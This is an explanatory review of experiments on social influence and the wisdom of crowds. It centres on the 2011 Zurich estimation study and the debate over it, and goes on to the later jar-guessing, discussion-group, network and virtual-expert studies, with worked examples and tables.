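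Hosseini and colleagues assume that each question has a single true ranking. Prelec and colleagues also recommend their rule for judgements of artistic merit, but the painting questions had correct answers only because they were about auction prices. If people disagree about merit because they value different things, an opinion that is more common than expected may just be one that its holders usually keep to themselves.

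## What did the 2011 Zurich experiment find about social influence?

In the Zurich experiment, people who saw one another's estimates gave more similar estimates and grew more confident, but the group's average got little or no closer to the truth. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) were right to present this as harm to the crowd in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, but a critic was also right to reply that the people in the crowd had become more accurate.

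### How the experiment worked

Many earlier studies of conformity asked about matters with no correct answer, such as abortion or nuclear power, and did not pay people for being right, so participants had nothing to lose by agreeing with others. Lorenz and colleagues wanted to ask questions with definite answers and pay people for correct ones. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 people. Each participant sat at a computer in an isolated cubicle and could not talk to the others.

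The six questions were about the population density of Switzerland, the length of its border with Italy, the number of inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and the numbers of murders, rapes and assaults registered in Switzerland that year. The researchers chose questions that students could make a reasonable guess at but probably not answer exactly. This seems to have worked, because participants came within 10 per cent of the truth in all five rounds in only 13 of 864 cases.

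Participants answered each question five times in a row, and what they saw between rounds depended on the condition. In the control condition they saw only their own last estimate. In the mean-only condition they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's 12 estimates from the previous round. In the full-information condition they saw all 12 of those estimates, with a graph of everyone's answers so far.

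Each group answered two questions in each condition. The researchers rotated the questions so that four groups answered each question in each condition, which kept an unusually hard question from making one condition look worse than another. This produced 24 group results per condition.

Participants earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth, 0.70 for one within 20 per cent and 0.35 for one within 40 per cent. All five rounds counted, and participants learned the answer and their earnings only after the fifth. They earned nothing extra by agreeing with the others, misleading them or beating them. The payments therefore gave them a reason to move towards the group only if they thought it would bring them closer to the truth.

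### Why the arithmetic mean did badly

Lorenz and colleagues had to decide which average to use before they could measure the effect of influence. The table compares three averages of the participants' first estimates with the correct answers to three of the questions.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
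| Border with Italy, in kilometres | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |

Most of the estimates were low and a few were enormous. If 143 people had said 132 for the population density and one person had said about 360,000, the arithmetic mean would be 2,644 and the geometric mean would be 139.

This kind of skew is common when people are unsure of the order of magnitude. For population density, a guess ten times too high is 1,840, which is off by 1,656, while a guess ten times too low is 18, which is off by only 166. The two errors are the same size as ratios, but the high one moves the arithmetic mean about ten times as far.

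The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3 per cent of cases, so a participant picked at random was usually more accurate than the mean. This is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem, which doesn't imply that the mean is more accurate than most members.

The researchers then took the logarithm of every estimate, which makes an estimate of half the true value as large an error as an estimate of double the true value. The average of the logarithms corresponds to the geometric mean of the original estimates. On this scale, the average was closer to the truth than an individual's estimate in 77.1 per cent of cases.

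The switch to logarithms changed both the group's answer and the measure of error, so the two percentages aren't a fair comparison of the two averages. The table still leaves little doubt that the geometric mean was better. But the researchers cited the 77.1 per cent as part of their case for using it, so the crowd's initial wisdom depended partly on choosing the average that suited the data. A group that didn't know the answers could have made the same choice, because the estimates are visibly skewed.

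In the rest of their analysis, the researchers divided each estimate by the true value and took the natural logarithm. A correct answer scores 0, an answer double the true value scores 0.69, and an answer half the true value scores −0.69. They calculated collective error and diversity from these scores.

### The estimates converged

Lorenz and colleagues reported three effects. The first was that the diversity of answers fell sharply when participants could see the others' answers, but collective error did not fall significantly. In the control condition, neither changed much.

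*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reanalyses the same data. In the mean-only condition, the first estimates had an average standard deviation of 1.39 on the logarithmic scale, so roughly two-thirds of them lay within a factor of four of their group's geometric mean. After participants had seen the others' answers, the standard deviation was about 68 per cent of its earlier value. Diversity, which is the square of the standard deviation, therefore fell by a little over half. The fall was about the same in the mean-only and full-information conditions.

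Two analyses tried to find the rule people used to revise their estimates. *Quantifying the effects of social influence* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2013) found that people in the mean-only condition moved towards the mean in proportion to their distance from it. The fitted share of that distance ranged from 27 per cent on the border question to 97 per cent on the population density question. *Improving Collective Estimations* found that a rule on the logarithmic scale fitted well, with a weight of 0.53 on the social information and 0.47 on the person's own estimate.

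Mavrodiev and colleagues concluded that differences between individuals play no role in how people adjust, but that doesn't follow from a single line fitted to everyone's answers. The average movement would be halfway to the mean whether everybody moved halfway or half of them ignored the mean and the other half adopted it. *Improving Collective Estimations* estimated a separate weight for each person and found that many people barely moved, while many others moved nearly all the way.

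How members move toward the mean affects how much diversity a group loses. If everybody moves halfway to the mean, diversity falls to a quarter of its original value. If a random half of the group adopts the mean and the rest don't change their answers, it falls only to about half. The Zurich result is much closer to half.

The people who resisted influence were often nearer the truth. On the border question, the geometric mean of all the first estimates in the reanalysis was 302 km, while for the people who resisted influence it was 714 km. The true length is 734 km. One possible explanation is that participants who had imagined a straight line between the ends of the border, which would measure about 288 km, were willing to revise their guess, while those who remembered how much the border twists had a reason to reject a low figure.

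This pattern appeared on four of the six questions. On the other two, the method found no distinct group of resisters. The reanalysis tried several ways of identifying resisters on the same data it used to measure the improvement, so it probably overstates the gains. Kao and colleagues' jar experiment found no such link between resistance and accuracy.

### Did the group's average improve at all?

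Popular accounts have said that influence made the Zurich groups less accurate. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* quotes the writer Jonah Lehrer's summary that "each round led to worse guesses". Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) also state in the introduction to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* that the collective deviation from the truth increased, although Schweitzer was one of the original researchers.

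Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that collective error declined slightly under social influence, especially in the mean-only condition, and that significance tests partly supported the decline. Their main-text phrase "without improving its accuracy" is therefore a little too strong. With only 24 group results per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The improvement was an accident of the design, because participants mostly guessed too low and the arithmetic mean they saw was too high. Moving a low guess part of the way towards a high figure often brings it nearer the truth, just as averaging two guesses helps when one is too low and the other too high. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledged that the geometric mean might have been better feedback, but thought most participants would not understand it.

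A rough calculation shows how strong this upward push was. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.39, the arithmetic mean is about 2.6 times the geometric mean. When the estimates move 53 per cent of the way towards the arithmetic mean on the logarithmic scale, the group's geometric mean rises by about two-thirds. On the border question, this would take the group from 338 km to about 564 km, much closer to the true value of 734 km. On murders, it would take the group from 174 to about 290, further from the true value of 198 than it started.

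Mavrodiev and colleagues explored this dependence in a simulation. Each simulated person's estimate moved towards the group's arithmetic mean but was also pulled back towards their own first estimate. With the spread of estimates the researchers chose, the arithmetic mean was about 43 per cent above the geometric mean, so influence always pushed the group upwards. This reduced the collective error when the true value was about two and a half times the starting geometric mean, and increased it when the true value was below that mean. When the true value was only 10 per cent above the starting geometric mean, strong influence pushed the group past the true value.

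They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence helps or harms a crowd without saying where the crowd's estimates start. That is a fair criticism of the original title for the mean-only condition. There was no such push in the full-information condition, and *Improving Collective Estimations* found no significant change in the average of the logarithms. The lack of improvement is easier to interpret in that condition, because people saw everyone's estimates and moved closer together around roughly the same wrong value.

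### The truth moved towards the edge of the range

The second effect concerns someone who consults a group and looks at the whole range of its answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured how central the truth was by sorting the 12 estimates and counting inwards from both ends. Their indicator is highest, at 6, if the truth lies between the sixth and seventh estimates. It is 1 if the truth lies between the lowest and highest estimates but outside the other ten, and 0 if every estimate is too low or every one is too high.

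The indicator is the largest *i* for which the truth lies between the *i*th lowest and *i*th highest estimates.

In the earlier example, the five estimates are 70, 98, 130, 140 and 152, and the true value is 100. The indicator is 2 because the truth lies between the second-lowest estimate, 98, and the second-highest, 140. If everyone moves halfway to the mean of 118, the estimates become 94, 108, 124, 129 and 135. The truth now lies between the two lowest estimates, so the indicator is 1. If everyone moves halfway again, the lowest estimate is 106, above the truth, so the indicator is 0, although the mean is still 118.

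Averaged over rounds two to five, the indicator was about one unit lower with social influence than without it, so an adviser would have to include one more person at each end of the range to be sure of enclosing the truth. The indicator fell more in the mean-only condition than in the full-information condition. The researchers compared this with a finding that gossip has more effect when it comes from fewer sources, but stronger influence does not obviously explain the difference, since the estimates converged about equally in both conditions.

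The second effect is largely a consequence of the first. When a group's centre is wrong and its members converge on it, the truth ends up near the edge of their range and eventually outside it, even if nobody learns anything false. This doesn't affect someone who uses only the group's average, but it misleads someone who also uses the spread to judge how wrong the average might be. In the five-person example, the standard deviation is about 30 at first, and the mean's error of 18 is well within it. After everyone has moved halfway to the mean, the error is still 18, but the standard deviation has fallen to about 15.

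Part of the measured gap may also have existed before anyone saw other people's estimates. The regression left out the first round because no feedback had yet been given that could cause a difference. But the researchers note elsewhere that first estimates seemed more diverse in the control condition, mainly on the crime questions. They suggest that people who expected others to see their answers avoided extreme guesses. If so, some of the difference in later rounds comes from the narrower range of estimates that the influence groups started with. That would still be social influence, but it would come from being watched rather than from learning what others think.

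### People became more confident

Participants rated their certainty about their estimates from 1 (very uncertain) to 6 (very certain) after the first and last rounds. They never saw one another's ratings. Confidence rose significantly more in both influence conditions than in the control condition. Lorenz and colleagues treated the ratings as a subjective measure of the group's reliability and the indicator as an objective one, and pointed out that the ratings rose while the indicator fell.

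However, participants rated their own estimates, while the indicator describes the whole group. Someone whose estimate has moved from an extreme towards the middle may well have reason to be more confident in it, even if the group has become a worse guide to its own uncertainty.

The confidence ratings are also a weak measure of knowledge. *Improving Collective Estimations* found that stated confidence explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in resistance to influence. Most people gave low ratings, including most of those who refused to change their estimates. Averaging only the more confident participants' estimates did not produce a better result on any of the six questions.

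### Farrell's reply: individuals became more accurate

A few months later, Farrell (2011) argued in a letter to the same journal, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that exchanging information had improved the participants' own estimates and increased their earnings, and that their confidence had risen along with this improvement.

The five estimates show how this and the original findings can both be true. The table gives each person's estimate before and after everyone moves halfway to the mean, and how many Swiss francs each estimate would earn under the experiment's payment rule.

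| First estimate | Squared error | Payment | Revised estimate | Squared error | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4 | 1.40 | 108 | 64 | 1.40 |
| 130 | 900 | 0.35 | 124 | 576 | 0.35 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 0.35 | 129 | 841 | 0.35 |
| 70 | 900 | 0.35 | 94 | 36 | 1.40 |
| 152 | 2,704 | 0 | 135 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| Average: 118 | 1,221.6 | 0.49 | Average: 118 | 548.4 | 0.77 |

The mean stays at 118, so the collective error stays at 324. Diversity falls from 897.6 to 224.4, the loss that Lorenz and colleagues reported. The average individual error falls from 1,221.6 to 548.4, the gain in accuracy that Farrell reported. Both fall by 673.2, as the diversity prediction theorem requires when the collective error stays constant.

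Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, who ran the experiment, accepted in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) that individuals had improved and said that the theorem had led them to expect it. They objected to Farrell's account of confidence because participants rated their certainty before learning their earnings, so success could not have made them more confident.

That objection is only partly convincing. Participants could not see that they had improved, but they could reasonably think that the others knew something, and that moving towards the others' estimates was safer than keeping a first guess. The experiment cannot show whether their confidence rose by more than their accuracy justified, because a rating of 4 out of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

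The stronger part of the reply concerns a decision-maker who consults a panel from outside. If the experts disagree somewhat and are fairly confident, the decision-maker will tend to assume that the truth lies somewhere between their answers. That assumption was sensible in the first round of the experiment and much riskier in the fifth. The decision-maker may not know which situation applies, because social influence is everywhere and some disagreement usually survives it. Rauhut and colleagues called the result "collective tunnel vision" and noted that it arises because people are trying to improve their own estimates. Each participant gains by moving towards the others, but the panel's range of answers becomes less useful as they do so.

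Whether social influence did harm depends on how the estimates will be used. If 12 investors will each act on their own forecast, the typical investor gains from seeing the others' forecasts. If a minister will ask 12 advisers and judge the risk from how much their answers differ, the minister should collect those answers before the advisers see one another's. If the minister needs only the average, the timing matters little, as long as influence doesn't shift the average.

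### How far individual accuracy can survive a worse average

Influence can also move the average away from the truth, and individuals may still gain. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, turned the diversity prediction theorem into a statement about change:

change in average individual error = change in collective error + change in diversity

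When people converge, their diversity falls, so the average individual error always falls by more, or rises by less, than the collective error. If they converge completely, the average individual error rises only if the collective error grows by more than the original diversity.

Suppose the five people in the example all agree on 130, perhaps because the person who gave that estimate is persuasive. The collective error almost triples, from 324 to 900. But each person's squared error is also 900, which is less than the original average of 1,221.6. Agreeing on any figure between about 65 and 135 would reduce the members' average squared error.

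Even if people improve on average, some can do worse. The person who first said 98 does worse by moving to 108, and much worse by moving to 130. This loss matters more if the person knew the answer than if the guess was lucky, since a lucky guesser has no reason to expect the same luck on the next question.

Pilgrim and Becker tested this with data from six published experiments, including the one in Zurich. Diversity fell in 90 per cent of 2,236 group trials. To separate skill from luck, they classified people by their accuracy on the other questions. Even the most accurate people were more likely to improve than to get worse. But they sorted people only into quarters, which could hide harm to a few real experts.

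The same identity explains why a study of influence can report either benefit or harm from the same data, depending on what it measures. In the Zurich experiment, the group's average changed little, while individual accuracy clearly improved.

### What the experiment cannot settle

All 144 participants came from one university, and all six questions were about Switzerland. On every question, the geometric mean of the first estimates was 12 to 55 per cent too low. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about groups that start too high, for which a mean inflated by extreme guesses would push people further from the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warned that the slight improvement in collective error might not carry over to other questions. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* describes a later experiment in which groups of 12 saw a geometric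 mean, which avoids this inflation.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Zurich data alongside data from three other experiments. They found that the effect of social influence on a group's average depended on how skewed the first estimates were.

The difficulty of the questions probably strengthened the effects of social influence. Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects on easier questions and among people who were more confident in their answers. Someone who knows a fact has no reason to change their answer, so a more knowledgeable group would have kept more of its diversity of answers.

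A participant could also deliberately distort the mean in the mean-only condition. The researchers removed ten values from their analysis. Five came from one participant who seems to have confused metres with kilometres and whose answers were 1,000 times larger than the next largest. Four others were jokes by participants who typed in an incredibly large number, either to see how far the group's mean would rise (in the mean-only condition) or to produce a steep line on the graph (in the full-information condition). The researchers removed these values only after other participants had seen a mean that included them. Galton had worried that cranks could distort a mean in this way.

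The participants exchanged only numbers. Lorenz and colleagues chose this to keep out leadership, persuasion and group pressure, and they regarded it as a mild form of influence. It puts little pressure on people to conform, but it also removes the main way a group can learn from its best-informed member. A criminologist who knew that there had been 198 murders could not have told the others that this was the correct figure. If everyone else's estimates stayed the same, entering 198 instead of 170 would have raised the mean on the other participants' screens by a little over two.

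## Have later experiments found that influence harms or helps?

Most later experiments have found that people's own estimates become more accurate when they learn what others think. The effect on the accuracy of the group's mean or median is smaller and less consistent. One experiment found that accuracy fell seriously, one found that it improved by about a tenth, and others found little change.

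The experiments differ in what people learned, which ranged from a single number to a live discussion, and in whether the researchers scored each person's estimate or the group's combined estimate. In the Zurich experiment, individual estimates improved while the combined estimate hardly changed.

### Guessing sweets in a jar

Andrew King of the Royal Veterinary College asked visitors to a university open day to guess how many sweets were in a jar. The full study, *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* (2012), involved 429 people. Some guessed without any information. Each of the others learned one number: the previous guess, a random earlier guess, the mean of all the earlier guesses, or the closest guess so far. King and his colleagues compared each group's median guess with the true number.

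The jar held 752 sweets. According to National Geographic, the 82 people who guessed without information had a median guess of 751. Groups told the previous guess, a random guess or the mean had medians from 882 to 1,109, or 17 to 47 per cent too high. People told the best guess so far had a median of 795, about 6 per cent too high.

This is the strongest evidence that influence can harm a group's combined estimate, but it comes from one jar, and a median as accurate as 751 was lucky. The formulas that Kao and colleagues fitted to data from their own jars imply that the median of 82 independent guesses varies by about a tenth from one crowd to the next. An independent crowd centred on the truth could easily have had a median of 680 or 830. A median of 882 would be surprising but not extraordinary, while 1,109 is too far from the truth to be explained by chance.

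The order of guesses also matters. When each person sees information based on earlier guesses, one wildly high guess early on can raise many later ones, especially if the information is the mean. Researchers would need to run many separate sequences to distinguish the general effect of influence from the effect of a few unlucky early guesses.

The good result in the last condition depended on King knowing the answer. With the spread that Kao and colleagues measured, about one guess in 20 falls within 5 per cent of the truth. After 45 guesses, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the best one so far is that close, so anyone who sees it has nearly been told the answer. *Social information use in adolescents* (2019) has a similar limitation. The teenagers' second estimates were closer to the truth, but the researchers had designed the task so that the number they showed was usually in the direction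 of the correct value. Both results show that people will use good information, but a group that doesn't know the answer can't tell which guess to pass round.

### Ninety seconds of discussion

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, tried to explain why the Zurich groups had not improved. They suspected that people need to hear reasons as well as numbers. They based this partly on earlier reviews, which had found that the Delphi method usually did better than independent estimates. In this method, members give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers (sometimes with reasons) and revise over several rounds.

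Undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania estimated seven percentages, such as the share of Americans who have a pet, and nine other quantities, such as the height of the tallest building. Each of the three conditions had 92 to 96 people. In one, people worked alone and answered every question twice. In the other two, they answered alone, spent 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, and then answered alone again. The chat page displayed everyone's first estimate and confidence rating.

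After discussion, people's second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of the 16 questions. People who worked alone did not improve significantly on any of them. The table gives the median individual error on four of the questions. The discussion figures come from the condition that paid people for their own accuracy.

| Question and true answer | Alone: first error | Alone: second error | Discussion: first error | Discussion: second error |
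|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest building (2,723 ft) | 1,770 | 1,673 | 1,723 | 1,148 |
| Earth's circumference (24,901 miles) | 24,977 | 24,975 | 20,500 | 7,099 |
| Population of London (7.8 million) | 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Americans with a pet (63%) | 13 points | 16 points | 23 points | 25 points |

The pet question is one of the few on which discussion didn't help. Most people probably guessed too low, so moving towards one another brought them no closer to the right answer on average. Discussion helped most on questions where people had little idea of the scale, and one member who knew roughly how big the Earth is could correct several others at once.

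Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the aggregate estimates of discussing groups were more accurate than those of people working alone. Their main tests do not show this, because they compare the errors of individuals, which fall when people converge even if the group's median stays the same.

They did use the group's median in one comparison, and on all 16 questions the median after discussion was further from the truth than the best member's first estimate. They took this as a sign that groups waste some of their information, but the test is very demanding. Among ten independent and unbiased guesses, the closest typically misses by about 0.11 standard deviations and the median by about 0.3, so even a group that used all its information would usually do worse than its luckiest member.

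The people who started closest to the truth also moved least. On 12 of the 16 questions, the group's best first estimators revised less than the others, and on every question the worst revised more. Gürçay and colleagues modelled this with a formula based on confidence:

second estimate = (*c*/*n*) × first estimate + ((*n* − *c*)/*n*) × group median

Here *n* is the size of the group and *c* is the number of other members whom the person expects to beat. In a group of ten with a median guess of 100, someone who guesses 150 and expects to beat six others keeps 60 per cent of their distance from the median and moves to 130. The model reproduced both the gain in accuracy and the convergence. Since it moves everybody towards the median, it would have produced convergence with almost any confidence ratings.

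Three raters coded every line of the chats to find out what in the discussion helped. Groups whose members offered more estimates, or said they had changed their minds, had more accurate medians. Groups that asked more questions had less accurate medians, perhaps because people ask when they know they are ignorant. All the coded categories together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so the content of the chats gives little practical guidance.

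Paying people for their group's accuracy instead of their own made no consistent difference. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes another estimation experiment that varied both the payment and whether people could see one another's responses. Seeing the responses reduced the wisdom of the crowd. The researchers attributed this to individual rewards, which they said increased conformity.

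### Averaging the conclusions of small groups

A crowd can also split into small groups, let each one discuss the question and then average the groups' conclusions. Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that small groups that deliberated were more accurate than large groups of independent people. Becker reviews their study in the 2018 doctoral dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and reports that participants described giving explicit arguments as an important part of the discussion.

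The average of a few groups' conclusions can be more accurate than the average of a thousand individual guesses if discussion reduces the individuals' shared bias. Suppose individuals guess 60 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The average of a thousand independent guesses will miss by about 60, because adding people doesn't reduce a shared bias. If discussion cuts the bias to 20 and the groups' conclusions have a standard deviation of 60, the average of four conclusions will typically miss by about 36. The groups must not talk to one another, or their errors will no longer be independent.

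Discussion helps only if it reduces the group's shared bias, and a persuasive but ignorant member could increase it. Navajas and colleagues didn't compare deliberating groups with groups that exchanged only written estimates, so their result can't show how much the arguments added. An experiment from 1973 made that comparison. Becker reports that spoken discussion improved estimates while written feedback did not, but suspects that the experiment was too small to detect a gain from written feedback.

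In 2011, schoolchildren in 49 groups of three followed a similar procedure. Each child separately guessed how many toffees were in a jar of 57, then the group discussed the question for up to five minutes and agreed on an estimate, and then each child guessed separately again. *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean* reports that the groups showed collective intelligence and that simply taking the geometric mean of the three guesses could produce it. If so, the discussions may have worked as a sensible way of averaging the guesses rather than a way of finding out who knew best.

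### Equal networks and star networks

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether it matters who can influence whom. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Thirteen groups were decentralised networks, in which every member was connected to four others. Another thirteen were centralised, star-shaped networks, in which 39 members were connected only to one randomly chosen person. The remaining eight groups were controls, whose members had no contact with one another.

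Everyone saw a picture and had a minute to estimate a quantity, such as the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. They then answered the same question twice more. Before each new answer, people in the networks saw the mean estimate of those they were connected to. Nobody knew the shape of the network, so the 39 people in a star network who were connected only to the person at the centre could not tell that the "average" they saw was a single person's estimate.

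Becker and colleagues measured error as distance from the truth, in standard deviations of people's first answers to the question. They calculated it separately for the group's mean and for individuals.

| | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised networks: error of the mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Decentralised networks: average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Decentralised networks: standard deviation of estimates | 0.96 | 0.55 |
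| Control groups: error of the mean | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Control groups: average individual error | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Control groups: standard deviation of estimates | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the decentralised networks, individuals became 23 per cent more accurate. The mean became about 10 per cent more accurate, improving in 12 of the 13 trials, and the median improved by 12 per cent. Unlike the Zurich experiment, this one found that the group's combined estimate improved along with its members' estimates.

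Recruiting more people could not have produced this gain. The mean of 40 independent guesses with a standard deviation of about 1 should vary by only about 0.16 through chance, but these means were off by 0.70. Most of that error was bias the members shared, and influence reduced it slightly.

However, the gain may be smaller than 10 per cent. On percentage questions, the networks' mean error fell by 0.10, but error also fell by 0.06 in the two control groups that answered them. On counting and pricing questions, the networks' error fell by about 0.04, while the six control groups' error rose by about 0.02. Subtracting the change in the controls leaves a gain of 0.04 or 0.05 for both kinds of question, which is 6 or 7 per cent of the original error. This adjustment is rough because there were so few control groups, but a rank test on the published trial results still favours the networks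 (*p* is about 0.03).

The mean could improve because accurate people revised their answers less. For example, if the truth is 100 and five people guess 98, 130, 140, 70 and 152, the mean is 118. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, it stays at 118. If the person who said 98 doesn't move and the others do, the estimates become 98, 124, 129, 94 and 135, and the mean falls to 116 because that person's guess now has more influence on it.

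Becker and colleagues found that, among all 1,040 people in the networks, those with larger initial errors tended to make larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41). Part of this is automatic, because inaccurate people tend to be further from their neighbours' average and so have more room to move, but the correlation was still 0.25 after they allowed for this distance. Their result therefore depends on people having some sense of when they are ignorant. If a group's least accurate members were the most stubborn, the group would move in the wrong direction.

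In the star networks, the group followed the person in the centre. The error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that person's first estimate was on the side that would pull the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Over all the trials, the error did not reliably rise or fall.

A central person can help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 is further from the truth than the mean but still pulls it in the right direction. The researchers also could not have picked good central members from their earlier answers. Across the different kinds of question, the correlation between a person's error on one and on another was only 0.04 for counting and pricing, and 0.03 for percentages.

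Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues disagree that network structure alone determines whether influence harms or helps, because its effect also depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

Becker argues in the dissertation that organisations should manage who communicates with whom rather than try to keep people independent. That advice suits a group that only needs a better average, but it is riskier for an outsider who uses the disagreement among members to judge how wrong the average might be. In the decentralised networks, the mean's error was at first 0.70 and the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.96, so the truth was usually well within their spread. By the third answer, the error had fallen to 0.62 and the standard deviation to 0.55. The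 average had improved, but the spread of estimates had become a worse indicator of its error, as in Zurich.

### Adding hidden experts

We usually don't know how much the members of a real group know, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from influence and how much from the quality of the information. Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017) controlled that quality directly in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*. They asked people in France and Japan difficult questions about large quantities, including astronomical ones. Each person gave an estimate, saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers in the sequence, and estimated again.

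The participants did not know that some of the answers came from "virtual experts" that always gave the correct figure. Each sequence contained 20 real people and 0, 5, 15 or 80 virtual experts, so the experts made up 0, 20, 43 or 80 per cent of it.

Jayles and colleagues scored each estimate as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the truth, so a correct answer scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1 and one ten times too low scores −1. They then used these scores to measure the groups in two ways. "Collective performance" is the distance of the median score from 0, and "collective accuracy" is the median distance of the individual scores from 0.

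Collective performance and collective accuracy can behave quite differently. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 10, 100 and 1,000, their scores are −1, 0 and 1. Collective performance is a perfect 0, but collective accuracy is 1. If they then change their guesses to 50, 100 and 200, collective performance is still 0, while collective accuracy improves to 0.3. Despite its name, collective accuracy measures how well the typical individual does.

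With no virtual experts, the estimates became less spread out, but the group's median did not improve significantly. This agrees with the Zurich result that when people who know little exchange only their guesses, the guesses converge but their centre doesn't move much. As the share of experts rose, both the median and the spread improved. When good information enters the sequence, influence spreads it to everyone.

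The French experiment included 29 questions and 5,394 pairs of estimates. Some people kept their first estimate, some adopted the number they saw, and some compromised. Others moved away from the number or went past it. The median person moved about a third of the way toward it on the logarithmic scale, so someone who had guessed 100 and then saw 10,000 would settle on about 480.

The people who kept their own estimates after seeing the group's figure had been the most accurate beforehand, and those who adopted it had been among the least accurate. With no experts in the group, adopting the figure brought these less accurate people roughly level with everyone else. When experts gave 80 per cent of the answers, the people who adopted the figure became almost perfectly accurate, while those who kept their own estimates missed the benefit. Confidence therefore went from an advantage to a handicap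 as the group's knowledge increased.

Jayles and colleagues' model also predicted that slightly wrong information could help more than accurate information. People tend to underestimate large quantities and move only part of the way towards the figure they are shown, so a figure that is somewhat too high can leave them closer to the correct answer. *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020) tested this and found that a moderate amount of incorrect information could offset the bias. The inflated mean had pushed up the Zurich groups' estimates in the same way. This method works only if someone knows which way people are biased, and an inflated figure would do harm if they were already guessing too high.

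*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports an experiment with groups of 12 in which some people saw an average and others saw the separate estimates behind it. People followed the average substantially more than the separate estimates. The researchers' model predicted that this would make individuals more accurate, but the data did not show this improvement.

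### What the pooled data add

Pilgrim and Becker pooled the Zurich data with five later experiments, including those by Gürçay and colleagues and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. A third, reported in *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019), tested whether exchanging estimates can still improve beliefs about facts when people have a political stake in the answer. The other two involved online or face-to-face discussion.

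Pilgrim and Becker found that even in trials where the group's mean got worse, people who revised their estimates after a discussion, or after seeing numbers in a decentralised network, were more likely to improve than to get worse. In star networks, however, people who revised in such trials were about as likely to lose accuracy as to gain it, much like people in the control groups who revised on their own.

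When influence reduces a group's diversity, the group's collective error can rise a lot before the average member becomes less accurate. In trials where diversity fell, the change in average individual error was lower than the change in collective error by about 0.64 times the group's original diversity. The average member therefore lost accuracy only if collective error rose by more than that amount. For the five people with a diversity of 897.6, collective error would have to rise by more than about 570, from 324 to nearly 900.

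Pilgrim and Becker also calculated how much an expert should listen. If an expert and the group's average are both unbiased, with independent errors, the expert's best weight on their own estimate is

*w* = group's variance / (expert's variance + group's variance)

An expert who is typically off by 10, in a group whose average is typically off by 20, should put 80 per cent of the weight on their own estimate. The combined estimate is then typically off by about 8.9. Under these assumptions, ignoring the group entirely is never quite the best policy, but weighting the two estimates equally would leave this expert off by about 11, compared with 10 if they ignored the group.

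Becker worked on three of the six experiments, so the pooled data are not an independent check on that work.

### Which results conflict

The Zurich experiment and the one by Gürçay and colleagues seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things. When Gürçay and colleagues applied their own tests to the Zurich data, they found that influence had helped there too. When they applied the Zurich researchers' logarithmic measure to their own data, the results again matched. In both experiments, individual estimates improved, but the group's combined estimate showed no clear improvement.

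The two also have compatible findings on confidence, although it rose in Zurich and showed no systematic change in Pennsylvania, because they measured it differently. The Zurich participants rated how certain they were of their own answers, while people in the Pennsylvania discussion groups estimated how many other members would do worse than they would. A group could become much surer of its answers without changing these estimates, since nobody's rank has to change if everyone improves together.

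The disagreement about payment is harder to dismiss. Gürçay and colleagues found no consistent difference between individual and group rewards, while the 2019 experiment found that individual rewards made people conform more and harmed the crowd's judgement. The two experiments used different tasks, and people in the Pennsylvania one had 90 seconds to explain themselves, which may have affected them more than the offer of a dollar for a good answer.

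The results for the group's combined estimate conflict most clearly.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on the group's mean or median |
|---|---|---|
| *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* | An earlier guess, or the mean of earlier guesses | 17 to 47 per cent too high, against almost exact without it |
| Becker and colleagues, decentralised networks | Mean of four people's estimates | Error about 10 per cent lower |
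| Becker and colleagues, star networks | One person's estimate, for nearly everyone | Better or worse, depending on that person |
| Jayles and colleagues, no virtual experts | Geometric mean of one or three answers | No significant change |

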